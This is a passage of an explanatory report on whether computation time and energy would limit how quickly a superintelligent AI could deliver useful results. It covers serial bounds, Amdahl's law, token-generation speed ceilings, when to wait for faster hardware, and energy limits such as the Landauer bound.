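# Whether computation time and energy limit how quickly a superintelligent system could deliver practical value

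## What the question is, and how time and energy are counted

A superintelligent system is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Most writing about such systems concerns what they could work out, but working anything out requires computation, which takes time and electricity. How much these requirements would delay useful results is mostly a question of computer science and engineering, and the people who have written about it disagree widely.

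Suppose a coastal authority has to fix the height of a flood barrier by the end of next year, after which contractors pour the foundations and changes become very expensive. The authority asks a highly capable AI system for a projection of how storm surges and heavy rain along its stretch of coast will change over the next fifty years, and the projection must be reliable enough to base the design on. An answer next March can change the design, but the same answer two years later would mostly be useful for planning the next barrier.

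Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on the economics and ethics of faster computing, gives weather forecasting as another example, since a forecast is useless if it takes years to compute but useful if it takes hours. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule that the value of a discovery is the value of having the solution now instead of at the later date when it would have been found anyway. For the barrier, getting the projection in March instead of June gains little because both are before the deadline, but getting it a month before the deadline instead of a month after gains nearly all its value. Speed often has a threshold of this kind. Sandberg's example is route planning in cars, which people do on a scale of minutes. Once navigation software was fast enough for that, further speed only added convenience.

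### Four waits

Four separate delays come between the authority's request and a finished barrier. Somebody has to obtain chips and the power to run them. The system has to reason about the problem. It will probably also need to run a large calculation, such as a simulation of the regional atmosphere or a search through many candidate designs. Then people have to act on the result.

The wait for chips and power is zero if a suitable data centre has room, but it can last years if the job needs one that nobody has built. Sandberg recounts a 1999 argument by Gottbrath and colleagues that, while computers keep improving, waiting longer to start a very long calculation can mean finishing it sooner. If machines double in speed every two years, the fastest way to finish a calculation that would take ten years on today's machine is to wait about 3.6 years, buy a faster machine and run it for 2.9 years,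 for a total of 6.5. Waiting helps only with jobs that would take more than about 2.9 years on today's machine (the doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2), so an authority with a deadline next year should start at once.

Many current AI systems reason by writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning system as one that generates intermediate steps before its final answer. It uses "inference-time scaling" to mean giving a system more computation while it works on a question, so that it can solve harder ones. Harder questions therefore tend to take longer. Nobody knows how long a superintelligent system would need to think, but *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an optimistic estimate. Even allowing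 a thousand transistor operations for each firing of a neuron, it has AIs on today's chips thinking 10,000 times as fast as people, so that a year of human thought would take 53 minutes. The page presents this figure as a point about what physics allows, not as a forecast. The figure is based on how fast transistors switch and doesn't show how many steps a hard thought requires.

Some questions require a large calculation even when the relevant equations are known. For example, a system that knows the equations of the atmosphere still has to solve them to learn what they imply for one coast in 2070. A more intelligent system might find a way to do this with less computation, but it can't skip the work unless the answer already exists somewhere.

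This report is mainly about the time spent obtaining machines, reasoning and calculating, but the time it takes to act determines how much those matter. If the barrier takes ten years to build, cutting a three-month simulation to a day shortens the whole project by only about 2 percent. But if the deadline falls within those three months, the faster simulation decides whether the barrier has the right height. Slow action therefore reduces the value of fast computation in some cases but not in others. The four waits can also overlap. Engineers can survey the seabed while the simulation runs, for example, so adding the waits together will usually overstate the total.

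### Operations, rates and energy

Compute is the amount of calculation a task uses, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, each stored in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes FLOPs as among the atomic or near-atomic operations of a processor, which is why they are a common unit. It adds that future AI chips may abandon floating-point arithmetic for something more efficient. We would then count a different operation, but the reasoning below would still hold.

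FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures its rate. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on compute as an instrument of national power, compares them to a stock and a flow, like the water in a reservoir and the water running through a pipe. A machine that performs one petaFLOP (10<sup>15</sup> operations) every second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). An exaFLOP is a thousand petaFLOP, and a zettaFLOP is a thousand exaFLOP. Many authors write the rate as "petaFLOPS", which is easy to misread as a plural.

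Elapsed time is the clock time from starting a task to having its result. When people call a machine fast, they often confuse throughput with latency. Throughput is how much work a machine completes per unit of time, and latency is how long a single step or message takes to finish. Fifty identical computers running fifty climate simulations in parallel have fifty times the throughput of one computer, but each simulation still takes as long as it would on one computer.

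The reason is serial steps, which people or machines must do one after another because each needs the result of the one before. Sandberg contrasts adding up a long list of numbers with calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another. A group of processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the partial sums in pairs, and so on, so a million numbers take 999,999 additions but only 20 rounds. The three-body calculation has no such shortcut, because the positions at each moment depend on the positions just before. A climate simulation has the same dependence, and so does a language model's output, which comes one token (roughly a short word) at a time.

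Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in joules or watt-hours, and one kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. The number of operations a machine performs per joule links energy to computation. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, lists 5.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per joule for El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, doing the high-precision (64-bit) arithmetic common in scientific work. For AI work, which can use much less precise numbers, he adopts 10<sup>12</sup>. This is a quarter of Nvidia's peak figure for 16-bit training arithmetic on its B200 chip, reduced to account for the time and energy that real programs spend on moving data and other overheads. Estimating energy from a FLOP count therefore requires knowing the precision of the numbers.

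### Two formulas

With these terms, two short formulas cover most of what follows. The one for time is

$$T \;\geq\; \max\left(\frac{W}{R},\; S \times t\right)$$

where *T* is elapsed time, *W* the total number of operations, *R* the machine's rate, *S* the number of serial steps and *t* the time each of those steps takes. It adapts a standard result that Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, sets out for students at New York University. He draws a computation as a diagram of instructions with arrows showing which must come before which. The "work" is the number of instructions, and the "span" is the length of the longest chain of arrows. No schedule can beat dividing the work perfectly among the processors, and none can beat walking the longest chain from end to end. Lecturers at UCSB, the University of California, Santa Barbara, teach these as the "work law" and the "span law";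 here they are the work bound and the serial bound.

A lower bound is of limited use if real machines never come near it. Westrick also gives a theorem showing that a scheduler will finish in at most the sum of the two bounds, and so in at most twice the larger one, if it never leaves a processor idle while some instruction is ready. The theorem assumes an idealised machine on which moving data takes no time, so real machines do worse.

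The formula for energy is

$$E \;=\; W \times e$$

where *e* is the energy per operation, about 17 trillionths of a joule on El Capitan's figures and one trillionth on Sharma's value for AI work. This counts the computers only. Cooling, power conversion and networking push the data centre's total to between 1.2 and 1.5 times as much, by Sharma's account.

Two examples with invented, round numbers show how much the results of the formulas can differ. In the first, the system orders an ensemble of a thousand regional climate model runs for the flood barrier, each with slightly different settings, to find the range of outcomes. The whole ensemble takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations on a machine that performs 10<sup>18</sup> a second. Each run has a million serial steps of ten milliseconds each, and no run needs another's result. The work bound is then a million seconds, or 11.6 days, while the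 serial bound is only 2.8 hours. More hardware helps a great deal here. A machine ten times as fast, through added parallel hardware, cuts the wait to 28 hours, and one a hundred times as fast cuts it to 2.8 hours, where the two bounds meet. Adding hardware beyond that, even to a thousand times the original, doesn't shorten the wait.

At El Capitan's efficiency, the ensemble uses about 4.7 gigawatt-hours of energy, however many machines share the job, up to the point where the bounds meet. The power it draws rises as the running time falls, from 17 megawatts over 11.6 days to 1.7 gigawatts over 2.8 hours, which is the output of a large power station. Adding machines to finish sooner can therefore mean waiting for enough electricity supply instead.

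Now let the system reason in a single chain of ten million tokens, each needing 10<sup>12</sup> operations and taking ten milliseconds. The total is 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which a machine of the same rate could in principle get through in ten seconds. But the serial bound is 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours, and extra machines do nothing to shorten it. The energy for the operations themselves is trivial, about 2.8 kilowatt-hours at Sharma's efficiency. (If the operator reserved the entire machine for this one chain and it drew full power throughout, the bill would be 10,000 times larger, which is a good reason to run other jobs on the same chips.)

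More hardware only raises *R*. Faster chips and shorter connections reduce *t*. A better method can reduce *W*, sometimes enormously. Sandberg cites the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies using about *N* log *N* operations, where the procedure it replaced needed about *N*<sup>2</sup>. For a million data points, that is roughly 50,000 times fewer operations. Approximation can reduce both *W* and *S*, with some loss of accuracy.

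### Who expects a long delay, and who does not

Several writers think computation will hold a superintelligent system back badly. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate that one would need far more power than a large industrial nation can generate. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points to problems too hard for any growth in computing to overcome, some of which even a superhuman system could not solve well. Ramez Naam makes a similar point about chemistry, where exact calculations remain out of reach after a trillionfold fall in the price of computing. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* considers the power plants needed for a 100-gigawatt computing cluster and predicts that the "robot revolution" will take decades at best. On Sharma's figures, such a cluster would draw about twice the average power of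 all the world's data centres in 2024. For the flood barrier, the worry would be slow simulation, since the model has to step through fifty years of weather in order. Some of these arguments do not address delay directly. Stiefel and Coggan doubt that current chips could produce a superintelligent system at all. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that it would improve itself at a runaway pace. Applied to a system that already exists, their reasoning suggests that its hardest results could come years late, or not at all.

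In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen replies to Naam that the discouraging theorems mostly concern exact answers to the worst cases, and that anyone who needs a practical answer can approximate, change the problem or use more hardware. Sandberg expects computing to become many orders of magnitude faster before it meets physical limits. Sharma concludes that today's energy supply could already support far more machine cognition than humanity uses, "so physical capacity is not what binds". But he calculated this ceiling from total power, and no one owns enough chips to reach it. Sandberg also concedes that signals already travel at close to the speed of light and that large physical systems respond slowly, so his optimism applies better to the work bound than to long serial chains or to building barriers.

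Part of the disagreement comes from estimating the computing resources needed for different tasks. Stiefel and Coggan start from simulating a brain in biological detail, and Naam from exact chemistry, whereas Gwern asks what a good enough answer would require. A good enough answer would also satisfy the coastal authority, provided the authority could tell before pouring the concrete that the answer was good enough.

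## Why more machines do not always give a faster answer

Adding machines to the flood-barrier ensemble cut the wait from 11.6 days to 2.8 hours. More machines could not shorten it further, because each run still had to go through its million steps in order. Most large jobs also combine work that many machines can share with work that has to be done in sequence.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out how much the sequential part matters. The formula that now carries his name is

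$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

where *p* is the share of the one-machine running time that goes to work other machines could take over, and *N* is the number of machines. Take a job of 100 hours with *p* at 0.95, so that 95 hours of it divide and 5 hours don't. Twenty machines finish it in 9.75 hours, about 10 times as fast. A hundred machines need 5.95 hours and a thousand need 5.1, so the last 900 save only 51 minutes. No number of machines gets below 5 hours, which means that the speed-up never exceeds 20.

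Sandberg traces the law to a job's span, its longest chain of dependent steps. The share *p* depends on the size of the job. If preparing the barrier ensemble takes one machine an hour, that hour is a smaller part of the total work for ten thousand runs than for a thousand. Extra machines are therefore often more useful for answering a bigger question than for answering the same one sooner. Ten thousand runs would give the coastal authority a better estimate of rare storms, but not an earlier one.

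Some work has almost no sequential part. Suppose an AI system is looking for a proof of a conjecture, each attempt takes an hour and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a program can check each attempt instantly. One machine would need 100 hours on average, while 500 machines would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one proof in the first hour. Adding more machines cannot bring the time below the hour that one attempt takes. The calculation also assumes that the attempts fail independently. If they all fail for lack of the same idea, 500 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one.

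### How short a step can be

The sequential part still goes faster if each step takes less time. For decades, chipmakers shortened the steps without any effort from programmers. In the Microsoft Research report *Spending Moore's Dividend*, Larus (2008) put the growth in processor performance at 40 to 50 percent a year over three decades. He saw multicore chips, which put several processors on one piece of silicon, as ending that improvement for sequential programs. Intel sold a 3 GHz processor in 2002, and clock rates today are still a few gigahertz. Faster clocks make chips hotter, so manufacturers have mostly used smaller transistors to add processors.

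Engineering limits the clock rate more than physics does. Sandberg estimates that current computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter would allow. Distance is a harder limit. Light travels about 15 cm in one cycle of a 2 GHz clock, so a processor can't get a reply within one cycle from anything more than 7.5 cm away. Light takes a microsecond, or 2,000 cycles, to cross a data centre 300 metres long, and a signal in optical fibre takes about 1.4 microseconds. Very fast computers therefore have to be small. A machine with a cycle of one femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond) would have to fit within about 300 nanometres.

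Moving data in and out of memory takes time as well, and for large AI models it usually takes far longer than the arithmetic.

### Why a language model writes one token at a time

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, so it needs the ninety-ninth token before it can compute the hundredth. But the chips can process all the tokens in a user's question at the same time, because the whole question exists at the start.

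Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates how long each token has to take. For every token, the chips fetch the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory and do about two operations with each. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which fill 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, reads 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory and performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At those peak rates, one H100 would spend 42 milliseconds per token on reading and 0.14 milliseconds on arithmetic. (One H100 has too little memory to hold the whole model, but the ratio is the same for any number of chips.)

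A chip serving a single user would therefore leave its arithmetic units idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators use that idle time by handling many users in one batch, because the chip then reads the parameters once for all of them. On these figures, a batch can grow to about 300 users before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. That raises throughput about 300 times and, on this simplest account, does not slow the answer for any user.

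In practice, large batches slow the response to each user. For every user added, the chips have to exchange more data and reread a stored record of that user's text, called the key-value cache. Erdil estimates that for Mistral Large 2, with 100,000 tokens of text per user, this record takes up 36 gigabytes per user, compared with 244 gigabytes for the model itself. With more than about seven users in the batch, the chips take longer to read the records than to read the model.

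An operator can also split one copy of the model over several chips, so that each reads only its own share of the parameters. But the chips then have to combine their partial results, four times in each of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. With Erdil's simplified formula, the time per token on *N* chips is about

$$320 \times 2\,\mu\text{s} \times (\sqrt{N} - 1) \;+\; \frac{42\ \text{ms}}{N}$$

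One chip would produce 24 tokens a second and eight would produce about 155. The speed peaks at 234 tokens a second with 26 chips, and a hundred chips would manage only about 160. Amdahl's law predicts that extra machines eventually stop helping, but here they do harm, because the cost of coordinating them grows. (Engineers would connect very large groups of chips in a different pattern, so the formula overstates the damage there.)

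In his fuller model, which includes the delay of starting each operation and the limited capacity of the network, the ceiling for five well-known language models is between 106 and 215 tokens a second on H100s, however much the customer is willing to pay. Across three generations of Nvidia chips, released between 2017 and 2022, the ceiling for one version of Llama 3 70B rises only from 105 to 152 tokens a second. These calculated ceilings roughly match the speeds that commercial providers reached in 2024.

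Those ceilings for the five models already include speculative decoding, a way around producing tokens one at a time. A small, quick model drafts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. A correction rule gives every possible text exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil finds that the method about doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, at a similar cost per token, when the large model accepts 80 percent of the drafted tokens. It works because many tokens are easy to guess, so it would probably help least in the hardest parts of an argument.

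### What fast service delivers and costs

By May 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, AI companies were selling the same models at several speeds, from slow batch processing to premium fast service. The fastest services use special hardware. Cerebras, a chip company, makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of memory right beside its 900,000 cores. It spreads a large model's layers over several wafers and passes each token from one wafer to the next, so the parameters never move between chips.

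OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on this hardware. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* describes that as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, and says capacity is limited. insideHPC's *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model* (2025) repeats Cerebras's claim of 3,000 tokens a second for a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b. All of these figures come from sellers, and most are maximums.

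Suppose a superintelligent system has to write a single chain of a billion tokens to solve a problem, about as much text as ten thousand books. The wait depends almost entirely on the speed of one copy:

| Tokens per second | Example | Time for a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard speed | 7 months |
| 100 | round figure | 116 days |
| 750 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 15 days |
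| 1,000 | round figure | 11.6 days |
| 3,000 | gpt-oss-120b on Cerebras hardware | 3.9 days |

An authority with a deadline next year could accept any of these waits for one chain, but at standard speed it wouldn't have time for a second chain to correct the first. The table is also optimistic about the time needed to reread the model's stored record. DeepSeek-V3, which was designed to keep this record small, needs about 60 kilobytes per token of text by Erdil's figures. After a billion tokens, the record would reach 60 terabytes, and a single H100 would take 18 seconds to reread it for every new token. A chain this long is practical only if the system keeps summarising its work and discarding the rest.

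Speed costs extra, though less than it did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that the fast mode Anthropic introduced in February 2026 offered 2.5 times the speed for up to six times the price, or 150 dollars per million output tokens. By November, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed up to 2.5 times the speed for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 at 40 dollars per million. At that price, a billion output tokens would cost 40,000 dollars, not counting input, which is very little compared with the cost of a flood barrier. Anthropic's companion page for programmers, also titled *Fast mode*, recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks "where speed matters less", which is sensible unless the task has a deadline.

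Generating tokens faster also doesn't speed up the whole job in proportion. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* reports that in the company's own test, tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable office work, ran 5.6 times as fast from start to finish. If the tokens really came 14 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that generating them had taken about 88 percent of the original time, and other steps, such as running programs, had taken the rest. Even instant token generation would then make these tasks less than nine times as fast.

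### More copies or a faster thinker

One side in the debate over how efficiently the brain computes goes further, arguing from limits like these that adding chips would allow more copies of a brain-sized network to run but would not make any copy think faster. By its estimate, a single AI chip performs about as many operations a second as a brain but has about a thousandth of its memory. A network as large as a brain would therefore need about a thousand chips, which could together run about a thousand copies at once, each at roughly human speed. A million chips would run a million copies at that same speed.

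The batch of 300 users supports part of this, since hardware that can run one copy of a model can often run hundreds at little extra cost. Adding chips beyond a certain number also slows a single copy down. But up to that number, more chips speed it up, and Llama 3 70B runs nearly ten times as fast on 26 chips as on one. Current models also aren't limited to human speed. People speak at about 2.5 words a second, and GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast writes roughly 300 times as fast. This is a poor measure of thinking speed, because people do much of their thinking without words and models write out many steps that an expert would skip. On the same rough scale, the 10,000-fold advantage that the *If Anyone Builds It* website describes as physically possible would require about 25,000 tokens a second, some eight times the fastest rate in the table.

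Copies can also make up for a lack of speed when the problem allows a parallel search. Suppose 95 percent of the billion tokens go on side branches that separate copies could explore at the same time. At 100 tokens a second, the remaining chain of 50 million tokens takes about six days, instead of 116 for the full billion. But the copies must be able to recognise a good result and pass it on, and some arguments have few branches.

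Specialised chips, such as those from Cerebras, raise the speed of each copy, but moving data faster brings diminishing returns. Erdil notes that chips from the company Groq read memory up to 24 times as fast as an H100, yet in 2024 they produced tokens only two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia-based service. Communication delays between chips explain most of the difference. The base delay in his model is 6.8 microseconds per exchange, while light crosses the metre or so between neighbouring chips in a few nanoseconds. Better engineering could therefore shorten the delay a lot before the speed of light becomes the limit.

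Shorter reasoning may speed up answers the most. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large generates tokens half as fast. If it needs only a tenth as many tokens to solve the problem, it still finishes five times sooner. Nobody knows how many tokens a superintelligent system would save. Making a larger model's layers wider, rather than adding more layers, also reduces the slowdown. The claim about copies holds for a given model on a given kind of chip, once it has a few dozen chips, but it isn't a general limit on how fast an AI system can think.

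### What speed is worth, and where it stops

Sandberg lists several benefits that faster computation can bring. Some grow roughly in proportion to speed, such as producing more results in a given time or freeing time for something else. Others depend on finishing before a particular event. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking arrives because detecting the quake, sending the signal and reacting now take less time than the wave needs to travel. Feedback control also improves abruptly once reactions are fast enough. A helmsman who reacts too slowly makes a boat sway from side to side instead of holding it steady.

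Research has thresholds of this kind too. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to allow several such rounds in a working day. That would change how researchers plan their work, because they could use each result to choose the next experiment the same day.

Speed is also sometimes valuable only because rivals are slower. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage in financial trading is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Much of that money comes from other traders, so the figure is a poor measure of what society gains from faster machines.

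Besides the slow response of large physical systems, he finds several cases where more speed stops helping. A sensor that takes readings twice as often collects half as much light in each, and if the readings become too frequent, random noise hides the signal. Rare software faults that depend on people or the environment take long periods of use to find. Nobody can make a sound decision before enough evidence has arrived. The coastal authority's tide gauge records one year of storms per year, however fast a system thinks. A system could compensate by learning more from old records, but only as far as those records contain the answer.

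Sandberg's paper reviews arguments and examples but doesn't measure any of these effects. Its median forecast that computing will improve by about 20 orders of magnitude comes from fitting curves to operations per second per dollar, or how much computation a budget buys. That could keep rising for decades while a single chain of reasoning got only slightly faster.

### When to start and when to wait

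The advice to start short jobs at once and delay very long ones follows from a short calculation. Suppose speed grows by a factor *g* each year and a job would take *N* years on today's machine. Someone who waits *s* years, buys a new machine and then runs the job will finish after

$$T(s) = s + N g^{-s}$$

years. Waiting a little longer adds to the first term and shrinks the second. The rate of change at *s* = 0 is 1 − *N* ln *g*, which is negative, so that waiting helps, only if *N* is greater than 1/ln *g*. For longer jobs the best moment to start comes when the run would take exactly 1/ln *g* years on the machines then on sale. That threshold is about 26 months if speed doubles every 18 months, and about 11 months if it triples every year.

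Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues derived this result, half in jest, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). In their example, a job that would take 41.2 months finishes 3.25 months sooner if its owner waits a year before starting it. The gain is small because the job is only moderately longer than the threshold.

In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues studied the reverse problem for the research institute Epoch AI. An AI developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and wants to fit as much computation as possible into training a model. Starting earlier gives a longer run on worse chips, and the best length is again 1/ln *g*. With hardware progress alone, the best length was about 3.6 years. Including progress in training methods cut it to 1.2 years, because a run that starts later can also use better algorithms. In a later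 update, Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improved 3 times a year and hardware 1.35 times, for a combined rate of about 4 times, which reduces the best length to 8.6 months. It also found that training runs for the largest language models had been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and would reach this limit around 2027.

Both calculations assume that a job stays on the machine where it began. If the owner can save a half-finished run and move it to new hardware, starting early no longer ties the job to old machines. The earlier ten-year job, with speed doubling every two years, took 6.5 years, including the best wait. Starting at once and always moving to the newest machine finishes it in 4.3 years, because the early work counts too. This assumes that moving takes no time and that somebody keeps paying for new machines. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a buyer with a fixed budget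 can spend it only once and gains nothing from the option to move.

Algorithms are harder to replace than chips halfway through a training run. In a case added in May 2026, a developer with a growing budget can add new chips during the run but keeps the original training method, and the best run length is 10.2 months. A renter whose work splits easily across many chips does best to wait until just before the deadline and then rent a huge number of them for a short time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains why adding chips can't shorten a run indefinitely, since more chips in one run have to move more data every second. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips and still needed about two months.

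Developers don't seem to plan in this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023), which came out of a mentorship programme run by Epoch and a Harvard student group, examined 95 past training runs. The longest took six months, within most of the proposed limits, but the runs used chips that were on average 2.5 years out of date, which roughly doubled the cost of the computation. New chips come out only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months often gains nothing. In a later comment on the paper, an Epoch researcher defended the calculation as an upper limit but agreed that developers weigh other things too. That seems right to the extent that 1/ln *g* shows when a run has become wastefully long but doesn't predict how long runs will be.

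When machines improve in jumps, waiting for one *k* times as fast saves time if it arrives before a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of the job's running time on the current machine has passed. For the 116-day chain of reasoning, a tenfold faster service would finish the job sooner if it opened within 104 days. But a chain of reasoning is unusually easy to move between machines, because its intermediate results are text, which a newer model can read far faster than the old one wrote it. The system can therefore usually start today and transfer that text when the faster service opens.

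## How much energy the computation needs, and how fast power can be supplied

A faster service can take over a chain of reasoning only if it has the electricity to run. Physics sets a minimum for *e*, the energy per operation, and today's chips still use far more than that.

### The floor under each operation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release heat. After the erasure the bit reads 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states of the memory have become one. Thermodynamics allows this only if the surroundings become at least correspondingly more disordered, which they do by absorbing heat. The least energy that erasing one bit can cost, now called the Landauer limit, is

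$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, or one per 0.7 trillionths of a joule. (CMOS is the technology behind nearly all current chips.) That is about 240 million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, but each operation erases many bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), a theoretical paper, explains how calculations erase bits. An AND gate, a basic circuit in a chip, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the information about which of the other three input pairs it received is lost.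 Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping only a 16-bit result loses at least 16 bits, and the gates inside the multiplier lose more along the way. If each operation is counted as 16 erasures, the H100 uses about 15 million times the Landauer limit per erased bit.

Some of the gap exists because a transistor must hold its state against random thermal disturbance, which Ho and colleagues estimate takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy. Much of the rest comes from moving data. In their figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 trillionths of a joule in the arithmetic circuit, while sending a single bit across the chip takes 0.6 and reading one bit from external memory takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

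They then estimate how efficient CMOS chips could ever become. They multiply the least energy per transistor switch by the number of switches an operation needs, then add the energy for charging the wires. They draw each input at random from a plausible range, which gives a distribution of possible limits. The middle of that distribution is about 207 times the H100's efficiency, and one standard deviation on either side spans about 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, chips would reach the middle value in about 21 years.

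The estimate leaves out reversible computing, in which a circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs. Such a circuit erases nothing, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to it. It also has to recover the energy stored in its transistors instead of losing it as heat, which would require a substantial redesign. Stiefel and Coggan accept the principle but doubt reversible circuits can work at the speeds processors need.

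### Energy per token

The energy used per token also depends on data movement. If one H100 drew its full 700 watts while reading the parameters of Llama 3 70B for 42 milliseconds to serve a single user, each token would take 29 joules. A batch of 300 users shares the same reading, which lowers the energy to about 0.1 joules per token. The billion-token chain of reasoning would then use about 27 kilowatt-hours in a full batch, or 8,200 kilowatt-hours on its own.

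Even the larger amount costs only about 820 dollars at the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues give for American industry. They also calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about 3,000 dollars in 2023, when the chip sold for 30,000 dollars. A superintelligent system might well need a larger model, extra cooling and many more tokens, but the price of energy is unlikely to delay the answer from a single chain of this kind.

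### How much improvement is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the remaining gains in chips and software separately. For chips, it adopts the 200-fold figure for current technology, then calculates how much more a different technology could gain. An 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, which erases 8 bits, and the note assumes that intermediate steps erase a few more, for a total of about 10. The Landauer limit would then allow 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule, about three million times the note's estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> for today's chips. Reversible computing could allow further gains.

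Forethought estimates a gain of about a trillion times from software, based on much weaker evidence. It assumes that a person's learning over a lifetime takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations and that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10<sup>29</sup>. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, the model needs 100,000 times as many as a person to learn. Forethought multiplies this by a further factor of between 10,000 and 10 billion, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The trillion is the midpoint of the combined range on a logarithmic scale.

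Nobody has measured how useful an operation in a brain is compared with one in a language model, so the software figure could be wrong by many powers of ten. It also covers only training, and a better training method wouldn't by itself reduce the work in a fifty-year simulation of the atmosphere. The chip estimate is more reliable because most of it comes from physics. Neither figure shows how soon anyone could achieve the gains.

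### Stiefel and Coggan's estimate

Stiefel and Coggan reach their pessimistic conclusion from the energy that brains use. They assume that a machine can match human intelligence only by carrying out computations as complex as a brain's, at the same rate. From this they build what they call the Erasi equation, short for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

$$E_{ASI} = E_{brain} \times f \times G \times s$$

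| Term | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E*<sub>brain</sub> | power of one human brain | 12 watts | an estimate of the brain's consumption |
| *f* | how much more energy a computer needs for the same work | 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> | a detailed simulation of brain tissue |
| *G* | number of people whose combined intelligence the system must match | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | world population in 2022 |
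| *s* | margin by which the system must exceed them | 3 | a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's |

The value of *f* comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so Stiefel and Coggan scale the power up to 2.7 gigawatts, which they describe as 900 million times the power of a real brain. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real brain tissue, so they multiply by that factor to reach natural speed.

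The result is 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts, about 2 percent of the Sun's output. If the system only has to exceed one person, the equation gives 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, still about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan call even this figure a lower bound, because the simulation omits many of the chemical processes inside neurons.

Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 225 million, not 900 million, so both results should be about four times smaller. That difference hardly matters for numbers this large. More importantly, the brain's own power doesn't affect the answer, because *f* is the simulation's power divided by the brain's, and multiplying by *E*<sub>brain</sub> cancels the division. Using the more common figure of 20 watts for a brain would reduce *f* proportionally and leave the total unchanged. The equation therefore multiplies the power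 needed to simulate neurons in detail, the number of people and the margin.

### Does a machine have to imitate neurons?

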